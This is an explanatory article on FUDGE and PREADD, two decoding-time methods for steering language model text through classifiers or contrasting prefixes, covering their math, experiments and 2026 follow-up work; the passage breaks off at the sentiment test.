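# FUDGE and PREADD: two methods for steering what a language model writes

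## What it means to steer a language model without retraining it

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) and PREADD (Prefix-Adaptive Decoding) are two methods for controlling what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Controlled text generation is the task of giving the finished text a chosen property, such as a formal tone or freedom from abuse, and both methods approach it by altering those probabilities as the model writes. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) adds a small trained classifier that estimates whether the completed text will have the property. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) compares the model's own probabilities with and without an added instruction, so it needs no classifier.

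Kevin Yang and Dan Klein developed FUDGE at the University of California, Berkeley, where Klein leads a research group on natural language processing. Jonathan Pei, also at Berkeley, joined them two years later to develop PREADD.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the partial text (the tokens written so far), the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the partial text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a marker for the end of the text or reaches a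 length limit.

Adding to one token's logit raises that token's probability and shrinks all the others by the same factor. Suppose the partial text is "The service was" and only three tokens can follow: "slow" with a logit of 2, "excellent" with 1 and "appalling" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "appalling" raises its probability to 42%, level with "slow", and lowers that of "excellent" to 16%. "Slow" is still 2.7 times as likely as "excellent", and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are unchanged.

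The probability of a whole text is the product of these stepwise probabilities:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Small changes to token probabilities compound over the length of a text. If steering makes each token of a 32-token text 10% more probable, the whole text becomes about 21 times more probable. Modest changes at each step can therefore redirect a paragraph, but they can also ruin it if each is slightly wrong.

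*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ordinary ways users already adjust how a model chooses each token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token and tends to produce repetitive text. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, while nucleus (top-p) sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. These methods change how varied the text is, but they treat a polite token and a rude one of equal probability alike. Steering needs a further signal about which tokens lead towards the wanted attribute.

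### The task: conditioning on an attribute

The model to be steered, called the base model, assigns a probability, P(text), to every possible text. The user wants to sample from P(text | attribute), the same distribution restricted to texts that have the attribute. If a text either has the attribute or lacks it, texts without it get probability zero, and each text with it gets its original probability divided by P(attribute), the share of the base model's output that has the attribute.

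This definition also captures the requirement that nothing else change. If the base model would write one formal letter twice as often as another, the steered model should too. Yang and Klein give the example of a system that translates Spanish into English, where making the English formal is useless if the translation loses the meaning of the Spanish. Mathematically, among all distributions that produce only texts with the attribute, P(text | attribute) is the closest to the base model as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

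Many attributes are matters of judgement, and for those the more general form is Bayes' rule, which Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, identify as the inspiration for many methods in the field:

P(text | attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text) × P(text)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute, and the second is the base model. The task is hard because the classifier assesses finished texts, while the model has to choose its next token before the text is finished.

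Real systems often depart from this target on purpose. Users want to make the attribute stronger or weaker, and most methods let them do this by multiplying the steering signal by a constant. Dekoninck and colleagues object that the result can then no longer be clearly interpreted as a conditional probability, especially when steering away from an attribute. The exact target is still a useful standard because it distinguishes producing texts without the attribute from damaging the texts that have it.

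### Writing many drafts and keeping the good ones

Rejection sampling steers a model without access to its logits. The base model writes a complete text, which is then checked for the attribute. If the text fails, it is discarded and the model writes another. With a perfect checker, the accepted texts follow the target distribution, P(text | attribute), exactly.

The number of drafts needed depends on how rare the attribute is. If a fraction p of drafts has it, the average number of drafts per success is 1/p. At 1 in 1,000, that means 1,000 drafts, so if each draft is 32 tokens long, the model writes an average of 32,000 tokens to get one success. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 drafts will contain no success, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 3,000 drafts. If the text needs two independent attributes, each this rare, the average rises to a million drafts. Demanding attributes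 really are this rare. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, the first lines of 154 Shakespearean couplets and measured a success rate of zero at writing second lines that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence.

When the desired attribute is common, generating drafts until one passes a check takes few attempts, which discussions of steering tend to overlook. On a set of highly toxic prompts, human raters employed by Pei and colleagues judged 56% of the base model's continuations toxic. At that rate, getting one acceptable continuation takes between two and three drafts on average, though some prompts will need far more. This approach also requires a reliable checker, and the user sees nothing until a whole draft has passed. Still, when a fault occurs in half of all outputs, it is worth comparing a steering method with a few redrafts before adopting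 it.

When the desired attribute is rare, most of the computation that rejection sampling wastes goes into finishing drafts that went wrong early. If the last line of a couplet has used nine of its ten syllables and can no longer rhyme, rejection sampling still completes it. Steering at every token is meant to avoid such dead ends as they arise.

### What each kind of steering needs access to

The clearest difference between steering methods is how much access to the model they require. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park et al., 2026) sorts them by the point at which they intervene, and the same order also ranks them by access.

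Prompting only requires sending and receiving text. The user describes the wanted attribute in words, which is easy and often enough, but wording doesn't give fine control over the attribute's strength. Dekoninck and colleagues note that telling a model not to mention cats may even make it more likely to mention them.

Decoding-time steering needs the logits, or the probabilities computed from them, at every step. The user's software changes these numbers before the draw and leaves the inside of the model unchanged. FUDGE and PREADD both work this way. FUDGE uses an attribute predictor, which someone has to train on labelled examples, and PREADD uses a second run of the base model with a steering prefix (the added instruction) in front of the prompt. In one simpler method, An and colleagues find the tokens that are unusually frequent in, say, polite text, and at each step add a fixed bonus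 to the highest-scoring of those tokens among the model's leading candidates.

Gradient methods reach into the model's internal states, the numbers that it computes on the way from the partial text to the logits. The standard example is PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a tiny attribute model to a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters; it was either a list of topic words or a classifier with about a thousand parameters. For each new token, PPLM works as follows:

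1. The language model processes the partial text, and the attribute model scores how likely the passage is to have the attribute.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which to shift the stored internal states so that the score rises.
3. The software shifts the states in that direction, usually three to ten times in small steps.
4. The language model computes new logits from the shifted states, and the software draws the token.

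Without constraints, this procedure soon produces text that scores well with the classifier but reads unnaturally. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise shifts that move the output probabilities far from the original ones, and they blend the steered and unsteered probabilities before sampling each token. The weights never change, but the repeated forward and backward passes mean that each token takes several times more computation to produce.

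Activation steering also changes internal states, usually by adding a fixed vector. A common way to get the vector is to run the model on two opposing prompts and subtract one resulting state from the other. This method needs no gradients while the model writes, so it takes much less computation than PPLM. However, the user has to choose, for each model, the layer at which to add the vector. An and colleagues also warn that disturbing internal states can harm fluency or reasoning.

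Fine-tuning continues the model's training on texts that have the attribute, so it requires access to the model's weights. It can give strong and stable control, but Yang and Klein object that the model also learns everything else about those texts. A model tuned on formal legal letters may learn to write about law as well as to write formally, which conflicts with the goal of changing as little as possible. Each additional attribute may also require another round of tuning.

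### Where token probabilities are available in 2026

FUDGE needs only the model's logits, which Yang and Klein list first among its advantages. How easy this requirement is to meet depends on what the companies that sell access to models choose to return. If they return any such values, they usually return a short list of log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities), which serve the same purpose as logits for the tokens on the list.

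OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, according to *Create chat completion*, a company reference page that covers its GPT-6 models. A separate setting lets the user add between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Support for such settings varies by model, and they may not be available for models that reason at length before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error that requests to GPT-5-series models could produce, which stated that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed both settings as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation.

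Google added log-probabilities for Gemini models to its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). They cover the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. Users can request 1 to 20 alternatives, according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on language models.

Anthropic is more restrictive. Its compatibility layer lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities and logit changes as "ignored". Recent Claude models also reject temperatures below 1, so users cannot sharpen the distribution.

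A limit of 20 tokens per step restricts both methods. FUDGE as published rescores the 200 most probable tokens. It still runs with 20, but it can promote only tokens that the base model already ranks near the top. The limit affects PREADD more, because PREADD compares each token's probability under two prompts and cannot do so for a token that appears on only one of the two lists. The process is also awkward, since the user's software must fetch the list, pick a token, send the lengthened text back and repeat, and this works only if the interface will continue a half-written reply. PREADD needs one request per prompt for each token, so a 32-token continuation takes 64 requests. Pei and colleagues concede that their method was already inconvenient and inefficient through OpenAI's GPT-3 interface.

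Both methods therefore suit open-weight models, which users download and run on their own machines, where the software can read the logit of every token at every step. An and colleagues used two of Meta's Llama models this way, and Pei and colleagues used Meta's OPT-6.7B. But a user who runs such a model also has access to its internal states and weights, and could use activation steering or fine-tuning instead. So for most users in 2026, limited access is a weak reason to choose FUDGE or PREADD, and the case for them depends on how much computation and data they need and on the quality of the text they produce.

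## Steering with a trained predictor: FUDGE

At each step, FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the attribute predictor's estimate of how likely the finished text is to have the attribute if that token comes next. It then samples the next token in proportion to these products.

The idea has precursors. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a function on unfinished outputs to predict a property of the finished output, such as its length, and added a multiple of that prediction to each candidate token's log-probability. When they forced an ordinary chatbot to write a 20-token reply, it padded a short sentence with "go go go". With the length predictor, its choices suited a longer sentence from the first token. GeDi (Ben Krause and colleagues, 2020) applies Bayes' rule using small language models that generate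 text with and without the attribute. Yang and Klein replaced these language models with an ordinary classifier trained on partial texts, and followed the Bayesian formula more closely than earlier methods did.

### The equation for one token

The software needs the probability of each next token given the partial text and given that the finished text will have attribute a. The probability that the next token occurs and the finished text has the attribute can be written in two ways:

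P(next | so far, a) × P(a | so far) = P(a | so far, next) × P(next | so far)

Since P(a | so far) is the same for every candidate token, it only rescales the results, which leaves the FUDGE equation:

P(next | so far, a) ∝ P(a | so far, next) × P(next | so far)

The attribute predictor supplies the first factor on the right and the base model supplies the second. Suppose the attribute is formality, the partial text is "We" and only three tokens can follow (the numbers are invented):

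| Candidate | Base model | Predictor | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| request | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| wanna | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.365, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the predictor is accurate, the total also means that 36.5% of the texts the base model would write from "We" are formal.

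Only the ratios between the predictor's outputs matter, so halving every probability would produce exactly the same text. When the attribute is rare, the predictor has to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.004, because that difference affects the result as much as the difference between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Training and decoding

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect finished texts, preferably written by the base model, and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it does not.
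2. Cut each text after every token and give every partial text the label of the finished text. A 32-token text yields 32 training examples.
3. Train a small classifier on these examples. Yang and Klein used LSTMs, an older and cheaper kind of neural network, with three layers.
4. At each step of writing, take the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, append each one to the partial text and run the classifier on all 200 results.
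5. Multiply each token's base probability by the classifier's output, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one. In practice the software adds logarithms, which avoids rounding errors with very small numbers.
6. Draw a token, append it and return to step 4.

Step 2 works even though "We" on its own is neither formal nor informal. The same opening appears in many training texts with different labels, and the classifier's training error is lowest when its output for that opening equals the average label. If 365 of 1,000 texts that begin with "We" are formal, the best output is 0.365, which is the probability needed in the equation.

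### Predicting the finished text

A classifier trained only on finished texts would judge each partial text as if it ended there. Yang and Klein illustrate the difference with a couplet whose first line, by Shakespeare, ends in "fear". The second line must have ten syllables and rhyme with the first. FUDGE completed the couplet with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear."

After "That's" the line has seven syllables. A method that scores only the text so far would favour "clear" because it rhymes, but the line would then end two syllables short. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme, but it brings the line to nine syllables and leaves room for "clear" as the tenth. A predictor of the finished line can score "pretty" higher because lines that continue from it more often end with the right length and rhyme.

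### When the output matches the target exactly

With a perfect predictor, choosing tokens one at a time in this way samples exactly from P(text | a), the target distribution. To see why, write each steered probability with its denominator and multiply the steps together:

[P(a | x₁) P(x₁) / P(a)] × [P(a | x₁x₂) P(x₂ | x₁) / P(a | x₁)] × … × [P(a | x₁…xₙ) P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) / P(a | x₁…xₙ₋₁)]

The predictor term in each fraction's numerator cancels the one in the next fraction's denominator, leaving P(text) × P(a | text) / P(a). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(text | a).

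The terms cancel only if the predictor describes the base model's own continuations. Its output for a partial text must equal the average of its outputs for all one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A predictor trained on the work of skilled poets would break this rule, because it would rate a difficult opening as promising if a poet could finish it, even though the base model almost never would.

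Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, specify that the partial texts used for training may come from anywhere, but the base model should write the rest of each one. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that if the base model writes the training texts, FUDGE's procedure converges to the same solution as training on the true values, which nobody can observe directly. Each label is a noisy sample of the true value, but the noise averages out. The proof assumes that the training error is well behaved, and it doesn't establish how many texts are enough.

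Yang and Klein met the condition on training data in two of their three tests, where GPT-2 Medium generated the training texts. In the third, they trained on sentences written by people. In every test, they either sampled from only the ten most probable tokens or took the single most probable one, so none of the tests sampled from the exact target distribution.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues recast FUDGE in terms of reinforcement learning. A reward function scores each finished response, and a value function, V, gives the average reward of the base model's continuations of a given partial text. Their method, Controlled Decoding, multiplies each token's base probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength of control.

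FUDGE adds the logarithm of an expected probability to each token's log-probability, whereas Controlled Decoding adds an expected reward. Suppose a candidate token leads to two equally likely endings, one with a 90% chance of being judged safe and one with a 10% chance. FUDGE averages the chances and multiplies the token's probability by 0.5. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being safe, as Mudgal and colleagues suggest, Controlled Decoding with λ = 1 averages the logarithms and multiplies the token's probability by 0.3. Controlled Decoding therefore penalises tokens with uncertain outcomes more heavily, and it would not sample from P(text | a) even with a perfect value function.

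If the reward is 1 for a text with the attribute and 0 for one without, V equals FUDGE's predictor output but has a much weaker effect. With λ = 1, the three tokens in the table above would get probabilities of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. Controlled Decoding therefore needs the strength setting, while FUDGE can work without one.

Mudgal and colleagues trained one value function with FUDGE's method, which copies the final reward to every partial text, and another with their own method, CD-Q, which learns from its own predictions one token ahead. The base model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the goal was longer replies, both value functions, applied token by token, produced longer replies than several standard fine-tuning methods did for the same departure from the base model.

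They also tried control in blocks, in which the base model writes several short continuations and the software keeps the one with the highest value. With 6 candidates, CD-Q matched the results of writing 50 full replies and keeping the best. The FUDGE version did worse, probably because its length predictions were much noisier.

When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token control improved the results little with either version. Control in blocks improved them substantially, but neither version matched generating many full replies and keeping the best one. The value functions were also inaccurate at ranking replies. Given pairs of replies that people had ranked, the FUDGE version picked the preferred reply 62.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a reward model trained directly on such pairs and 50% for guessing. The theory guarantees that the predictor is trained toward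 the right target, but a vague attribute and noisy labels can still leave it too inaccurate to help at each token.

### The three tests of 2021

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on tasks that ranged from following strict rules to controlling style. One task was to complete Shakespearean couplets, which GPT-2 Medium never did correctly unaided. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts generated by the model. These texts contained essentially no correct couplets, but each property was common enough on its own for a predictor to learn it.

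A rule-based checker passed 44% of FUDGE's lines, against 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM, the gradient method. PPLM failed because its predictors, which read the model's internal states, could barely detect metre or rhyme. FUDGE's lines were less fluent than the base model's, with a perplexity of 71 against 44. The checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's lines, mainly because it rejects loose rhymes, shortened syllables and words missing from its dictionary. Its score therefore measures how well lines follow strict rules and is a poor measure of the quality of the verse.

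The second test asked for text on seven topics, such as space or politics, each defined by a list of words. The predictor estimated whether a given word would appear later in the text. For each topic, FUDGE wrote three 80-token texts from each of 20 openings, 420 texts in all. To avoid rewarding a method for repeating the list, Yang and Klein counted related words that were not on it. FUDGE's texts contained an average of 0.59 different words of this kind, compared with 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for the base model. The gap between FUDGE and PPLM is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

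Human raters saw a larger difference. In direct comparisons, they marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. They also rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent, at 4.16 out of 5 against 4.05. A simpler method that added a fixed bonus to the listed words often just repeated them, and raters gave it 2.50 for fluency. FUDGE took 15 minutes to produce all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours.

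The third test steered a Spanish-to-English translation model towards formal English, using transcripts of casual conversation. A separate classifier scored the formality of the results. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 16.98 to 17.96. Rewriting the translations with a second model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87, because the rewrites lost the meaning.

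FUDGE thus preserved the meaning well but changed the style only a little. Yang and Klein note that many of its changes only corrected capitalization or punctuation. Of the three tests, the couplets give the strongest evidence for predicting the finished text, because the margin is large and success is clearly defined.

### Settings and faults

The two main settings are the number of candidates and the strength of control. In the topic test, the strength λ was roughly the number of listed words that the text should go on to use. Yang and Klein varied both settings:

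| Strength (λ) | Candidates | Related words per text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.49 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.54 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.59 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.61 | 49.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.76 | 56.5 |

Going from 200 candidate tokens to 400 gained almost nothing on this task. The number of candidates matters more when the right token is improbable, such as a rare rhyme. More candidates also require more predictions. With 200 candidates per token, a 32-token text requires 6,400. A one-directional LSTM can save its state for the partial text and process only the new token each time, but a classifier such as BERT has to process the whole text again.

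**Strength.** For most attributes, the user can raise the predictor's output to the power λ. With λ = 2, the three tokens in the formality example get 0.11, 0.89 and 0.001. Yang and Klein left λ at 1 in the couplet and translation tests because any other value departs from Bayes' rule. In the topic tests, the texts contained more related words at λ = 8, but perplexity rose by more than a third. At λ = 2 FUDGE did only as well as PPLM, so part of its lead in related words came from the choice of λ.

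The predictor must divide text into the same tokens as the base model. A user can attach it to a newer or larger model that shares those tokens, although its predictions will still describe the original model's continuations. This mismatch may matter little in practice. Mudgal and colleagues moved a CD-Q value function to two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and when they used it to steer text block by block, it still performed as well as generating several full replies and keeping the best.

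**Several attributes.** To combine attributes, the software adds the logarithms of the predictors' outputs. This is correct only if the attributes are independent given the partial text. Two predictors that detect the same thing, such as politeness and courtesy, count the evidence twice, which has the same effect as setting λ to 2. Attributes can also conflict. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpful and harmless replies, the replies grew longer. A second predictor kept the length down but reduced the improvement.

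FUDGE does not guarantee the desired result. It can fail because the predictor is wrong or because every good token lies outside the candidate list. It can also reach a dead end without warning, since step 5 rescales the products to sum to one even when the predictor gives every candidate almost no chance. More than half of the couplets failed, mostly on rhyme or on ending the sentence at the tenth syllable. Where a reliable checker exists, the obvious remedy is to combine FUDGE with rejection sampling. At a success rate of 44%, a correct line would take between two and three attempts on average, though the checker accepts no rhyme for the last word of some first lines. Yang and Klein expected this combination to help but did not test it thoroughly.

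### FUDGE in 2026

Researchers still use the method with current models. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) steer a language model with two BERT classifiers, one that rewards engaging phrasing and one that penalises clickbait. They trained both classifiers on every partial headline, giving short ones less weight because a word or two reveals little about style.

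Their formula adds the predicted probabilities rather than their logarithms, which makes it closer to Controlled Decoding than to FUDGE. At the penalty strength they used, a token that is certain to lead to clickbait still keeps 37% of its original weight. The only evidence is a few example headlines, and the penalty doesn't always seem to help. One headline written with it begins "Behind Closed Doors" and ends with "Encryption Secrets", while the version without it is plainer.

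A better-measured case comes from language teaching, where a chatbot has to use the grammar a learner is practising. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated a 2025 system by Dominik Glandorf and colleagues that applied FUDGE to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a BERT classifier for each of 29 grammar skills. When asked for one to six constructions at once, the unsteered model produced 53.8% of them on average, a fine-tuned version 56.2% and FUDGE 69.1%.

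McCurdy and colleagues then did better with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partial texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. It produced 67.5% of the constructions with 4 texts, 71.6% with 8 and 78.1% with 32. FUDGE fixes each token as it goes, so it cannot undo an early choice that turns out badly. Their system also replaced the trained classifiers with short programs that check grammar, so it needed no labelled examples, but the researchers revised the programs for eight skills by hand after poor first results.

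Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the same prediction as FUDGE, but as a cut-off. Their method blocks any token after which the chance of a safe reply falls below a threshold c, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. With a threshold of 0.1, it would block "wanna" in the earlier example and keep "want" twice as likely as "request".

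The threshold limits how often steering disturbs replies that would have been safe anyway. If the base model is safe 90% of the time on every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11% of its safe replies and a threshold of 0.2 at most 3%. These limits assume perfect predictions, so for real predictors the researchers set the threshold using a separate sample of safe replies.

Exact FUDGE would not have this problem, because P(text | a) keeps the relative probabilities of all safe texts unchanged. The argument for a cut-off is that real predictors make errors, and with a cut-off an error changes the outcome only when it moves a token across the threshold. In tests on three models, the cut-off kept replies closer to the base model's than Controlled Decoding did at a similar level of safety. Einbinder and colleagues did not compare the cut-off with FUDGE's plain multiplication.

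## Steering with two prompts: PREADD

PREADD replaces FUDGE's trained classifier with a second run of the base model, in which a steering prefix is added to the prompt. A multiplier called the control strength, α, amplifies or reverses the prefix's effect.

### The procedure

1. Write a steering prefix that describes the attribute, such as a sentence announcing that the text is toxic.
2. Run the base model on the prompt and partial text alone, which gives P(next | text) for every token.
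3. Run it again with the prefix in front, which gives P(next | prefix, text).
4. For each token, take the difference of the log-probabilities: d = log P(next | prefix, text) − log P(next | text).
5. Add αd to the log-probability from step 2 and apply softmax.
6. Draw a token, append it to both versions of the text and return to step 2.

Collecting the terms in step 5 and converting back from logarithms gives the PREADD equation:

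P(steered) ∝ P(next | prefix, text)^α × P(next | text)^(1−α)

At α = 0 the prefix has no effect. At α = 1 the second factor disappears, leaving ordinary prompting. At α = 2 the prefix's effect counts twice, and at α = −1 it works in reverse. Suppose the partial text is "My neighbour is", the prefix announces toxic text, and only three tokens can follow (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Without prefix | With prefix | Weight at α = −1 | Steered, α = −1 | Steered, α = 2 |
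|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| kind | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| scum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2²/0.4 = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The prefix doesn't change the probability of "a", so the weight of "a" stays at 0.5. Its share falls to 0.33 because the weights now add up to 1.5.

### Asking for toxic text in order to avoid it

Simply asking for harmless text gave mixed results. When Pei and colleagues told OPT-6.7B that the text to come did not exhibit gender stereotypes, its measured gender bias rose from 0.201 to 0.254. The same sentence lowered GPT-J-6B's bias from 0.252 to 0.219. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, so current chat models may handle such requests better.

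Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) had already given two reasons for asking for the bad text in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. Language models of the time often handled negation poorly, and a description of the fault doesn't need any. It is also easy to describe several faults separately and steer away from all of them.

### How nonsense gets in

A fourth token, a stray scrap of computer code, might have a probability of 0.001 without the prefix and 0.00001 with it. At α = −1 its weight is 0.001²/0.00001 = 0.1, the same as that of "scum", and the software would draw it about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. At α = −2 its weight is 10, and the software would draw it about three-quarters of the time. The token is improbable in both runs, and its weight is high only because it is even more improbable with the prefix.

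Pei and colleagues found that text tends to degenerate once α goes above about 2.5 or below about -2.5, mostly when they amplified a prefix. They propose truncating the candidates first, with top-k or nucleus sampling, and applying the control only to the tokens that remain. A nucleus of 0.9 would remove the stray token here. Keeping the top 100 tokens might not, since a token with a probability of 0.001 can easily rank that high. Their PREADD experiments sampled from the full vocabulary, so the perplexities they report reflect any nonsensical tokens that were sampled.

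Later methods include the cut-off. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a prompt for the wanted behaviour with a prompt against it, and discards every token whose probability under the first prompt is below a set fraction of the top token's. A ratio also does not reflect whether the steering model is confident, a broader weakness that *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes and that a cut-off does not fix.

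### The attribute predictor inside the difference

Bayes' rule connects PREADD to FUDGE. The probability that the prefix stood in front of the text, given the text and a candidate token, is

P(prefix | text, next) = P(prefix | text) × P(next | prefix, text) / P(next | text)

The fraction on the right is e^d, and P(prefix | text) is the same for every candidate. The PREADD equation therefore becomes

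P(steered) ∝ P(next | text) × P(prefix | text, next)^α

This is FUDGE's equation with strength α, and the base model serves as its own attribute predictor. In the example, "scum" doubles the probability that someone introduced the text as toxic, while "kind" cuts it to a third. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same derivation for a closely related method.

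To steer away from an attribute, FUDGE can multiply each token's probability by the probability that the text lacks the attribute, 1 − P, whereas PREADD at α = −1 divides by P. Suppose a fifth of the texts that begin "My neighbour is" are toxic. Exact conditioning on non-toxic text would then give the three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, a much milder change than PREADD's 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. Division also keeps boosting the less toxic token even when both are nearly harmless, which is how the stray token gets its weight. If one token carries a 1% chance of toxicity and another 0.1%, FUDGE's factors are 0.99 and 0.999, but PREADD's factor for the second is ten times its factor for the first.

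The derivation is exact only if the unprefixed probabilities are an average of the prefixed ones over every possible prefix, weighted by how likely each prefix is. Nothing ensures this, because without a prefix the model treats the text as the start of a document. Sanchez and colleagues point out that image generators need special training, in which developers sometimes drop the description, to produce distributions both with and without one. Language models can produce both prefixed and unprefixed distributions without special training because they learn from passages of limited length, but that does not make the two consistent. Even with a consistent model, the totals at each step cancel over a whole text only at α = 0 and α = 1, so sampling at other strengths does not exactly match a reweighted distribution of whole texts.

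### Choosing the prefix

Pei and colleagues tried two kinds of prefix against toxicity. The static prefix is one handwritten sentence that describes the text to come as stereotyping, threatening, sexually explicit or profane. For the retrieved prefix, they collected 1,000 highly toxic sentences and, for each prompt, used the one closest to it in meaning. Neither kind led to lower toxicity than the other on every set of prompts. Retrieval also requires a labelled collection, which removes much of PREADD's advantage over FUDGE.

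The wording of the prompts also matters. Schick and colleagues found that full descriptions of a fault worked better than keywords such as "rude" or "violent". For *RLCD*, a later training method, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) advise writing two opposing prompts that differ in as few words as possible, so that the contrast reflects the attribute and little else. PREADD usually breaks this rule by comparing a prefix with no prefix, so d also includes the effect of putting any introductory sentence in front of the text.

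### Choosing the strength

Pei and colleagues varied α in all three tasks. In the table, α is negative for toxicity and gender bias and positive for sentiment. The sentiment task was to continue positive film reviews negatively. The row for α = 0 shows the base model.

| Size of α | Toxicity score | Perplexity (toxicity) | Gender bias | Sentiment success | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
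| 0 | 0.375 | 62.9 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.329 | 61.0 | 0.179 | 0.226 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 69.1 | 0.157 | 0.412 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.272 | 74.0 | 0.149 | 0.543 | 64.7 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 83.3 | 0.150 | 0.631 | 68.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.253 | 82.3 | 0.153 | 0.612 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 96.6 | 0.158 | 0.466 | 88.3 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 139.0 | 0.164 | 0.413 | 129.8 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 198.4 | 0.164 | 0.478 | 194.4 |

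Gender bias is lowest at α = −1.5, and sentiment success peaks at α = 2. Toxicity keeps falling as α becomes more negative, but past −2.5 perplexity rises steeply and the continuations become less relevant to the prompt. Some of the drop in toxicity past that point may not be a real improvement, since gibberish also tends to score as non-toxic. A sensible way to set α is to start at −1 or 2, truncate the candidates, and stop increasing the strength when perplexity starts to rise faster than the attribute improves.

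The other drawback is that PREADD runs the model twice per token. Both runs use the same weights, so memory use grows much less than computation. Sanchez and colleagues tested whether the extra computation would be better used to run a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each option did better on two of the other four. Dekoninck and colleagues reduced the number of model calls in such combinations of runs by up to 64% by drafting several tokens with less computation and then checking them together.

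### The gender-bias test

Pei and colleagues took sentences about 40 occupations from WinoBias, a dataset built around gender stereotypes, and cut each off just before a pronoun. They defined bias as the distance between 0.5 and the probability of a female pronoun, averaged over the occupations. With the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." and α = −1, PREADD lowered bias from 0.201 to 0.157. FUDGE left it at 0.201, probably because its predictor could not learn such a subtle attribute from 792 training examples. The result supports using PREADD where labelled data are scarce, but it is little evidence of how PREADD compares with FUDGE when the predictor is well trained.

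PREADD's success is also limited because it seems to have pushed towards "she" in general more than it removed stereotypes. It raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 of the 40 occupations, including most of those where it was already above one half. This moved "mechanic" (0.28 to 0.51) and "farmer" (0.21 to 0.44) closer to an even split, but "hairdresser" (0.70 to 0.75) and "supervisor" (0.56 to 0.68) further from it. Average bias fell largely because the base model favoured male pronouns for 30 of the occupations.

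### The sentiment test

For the sentiment test, they took the first 32 tokens of film reviews and asked for 64-token continuations with the opposite sentiment. A classifier with 96% accuracy judged the results. PREADD used α = 2:

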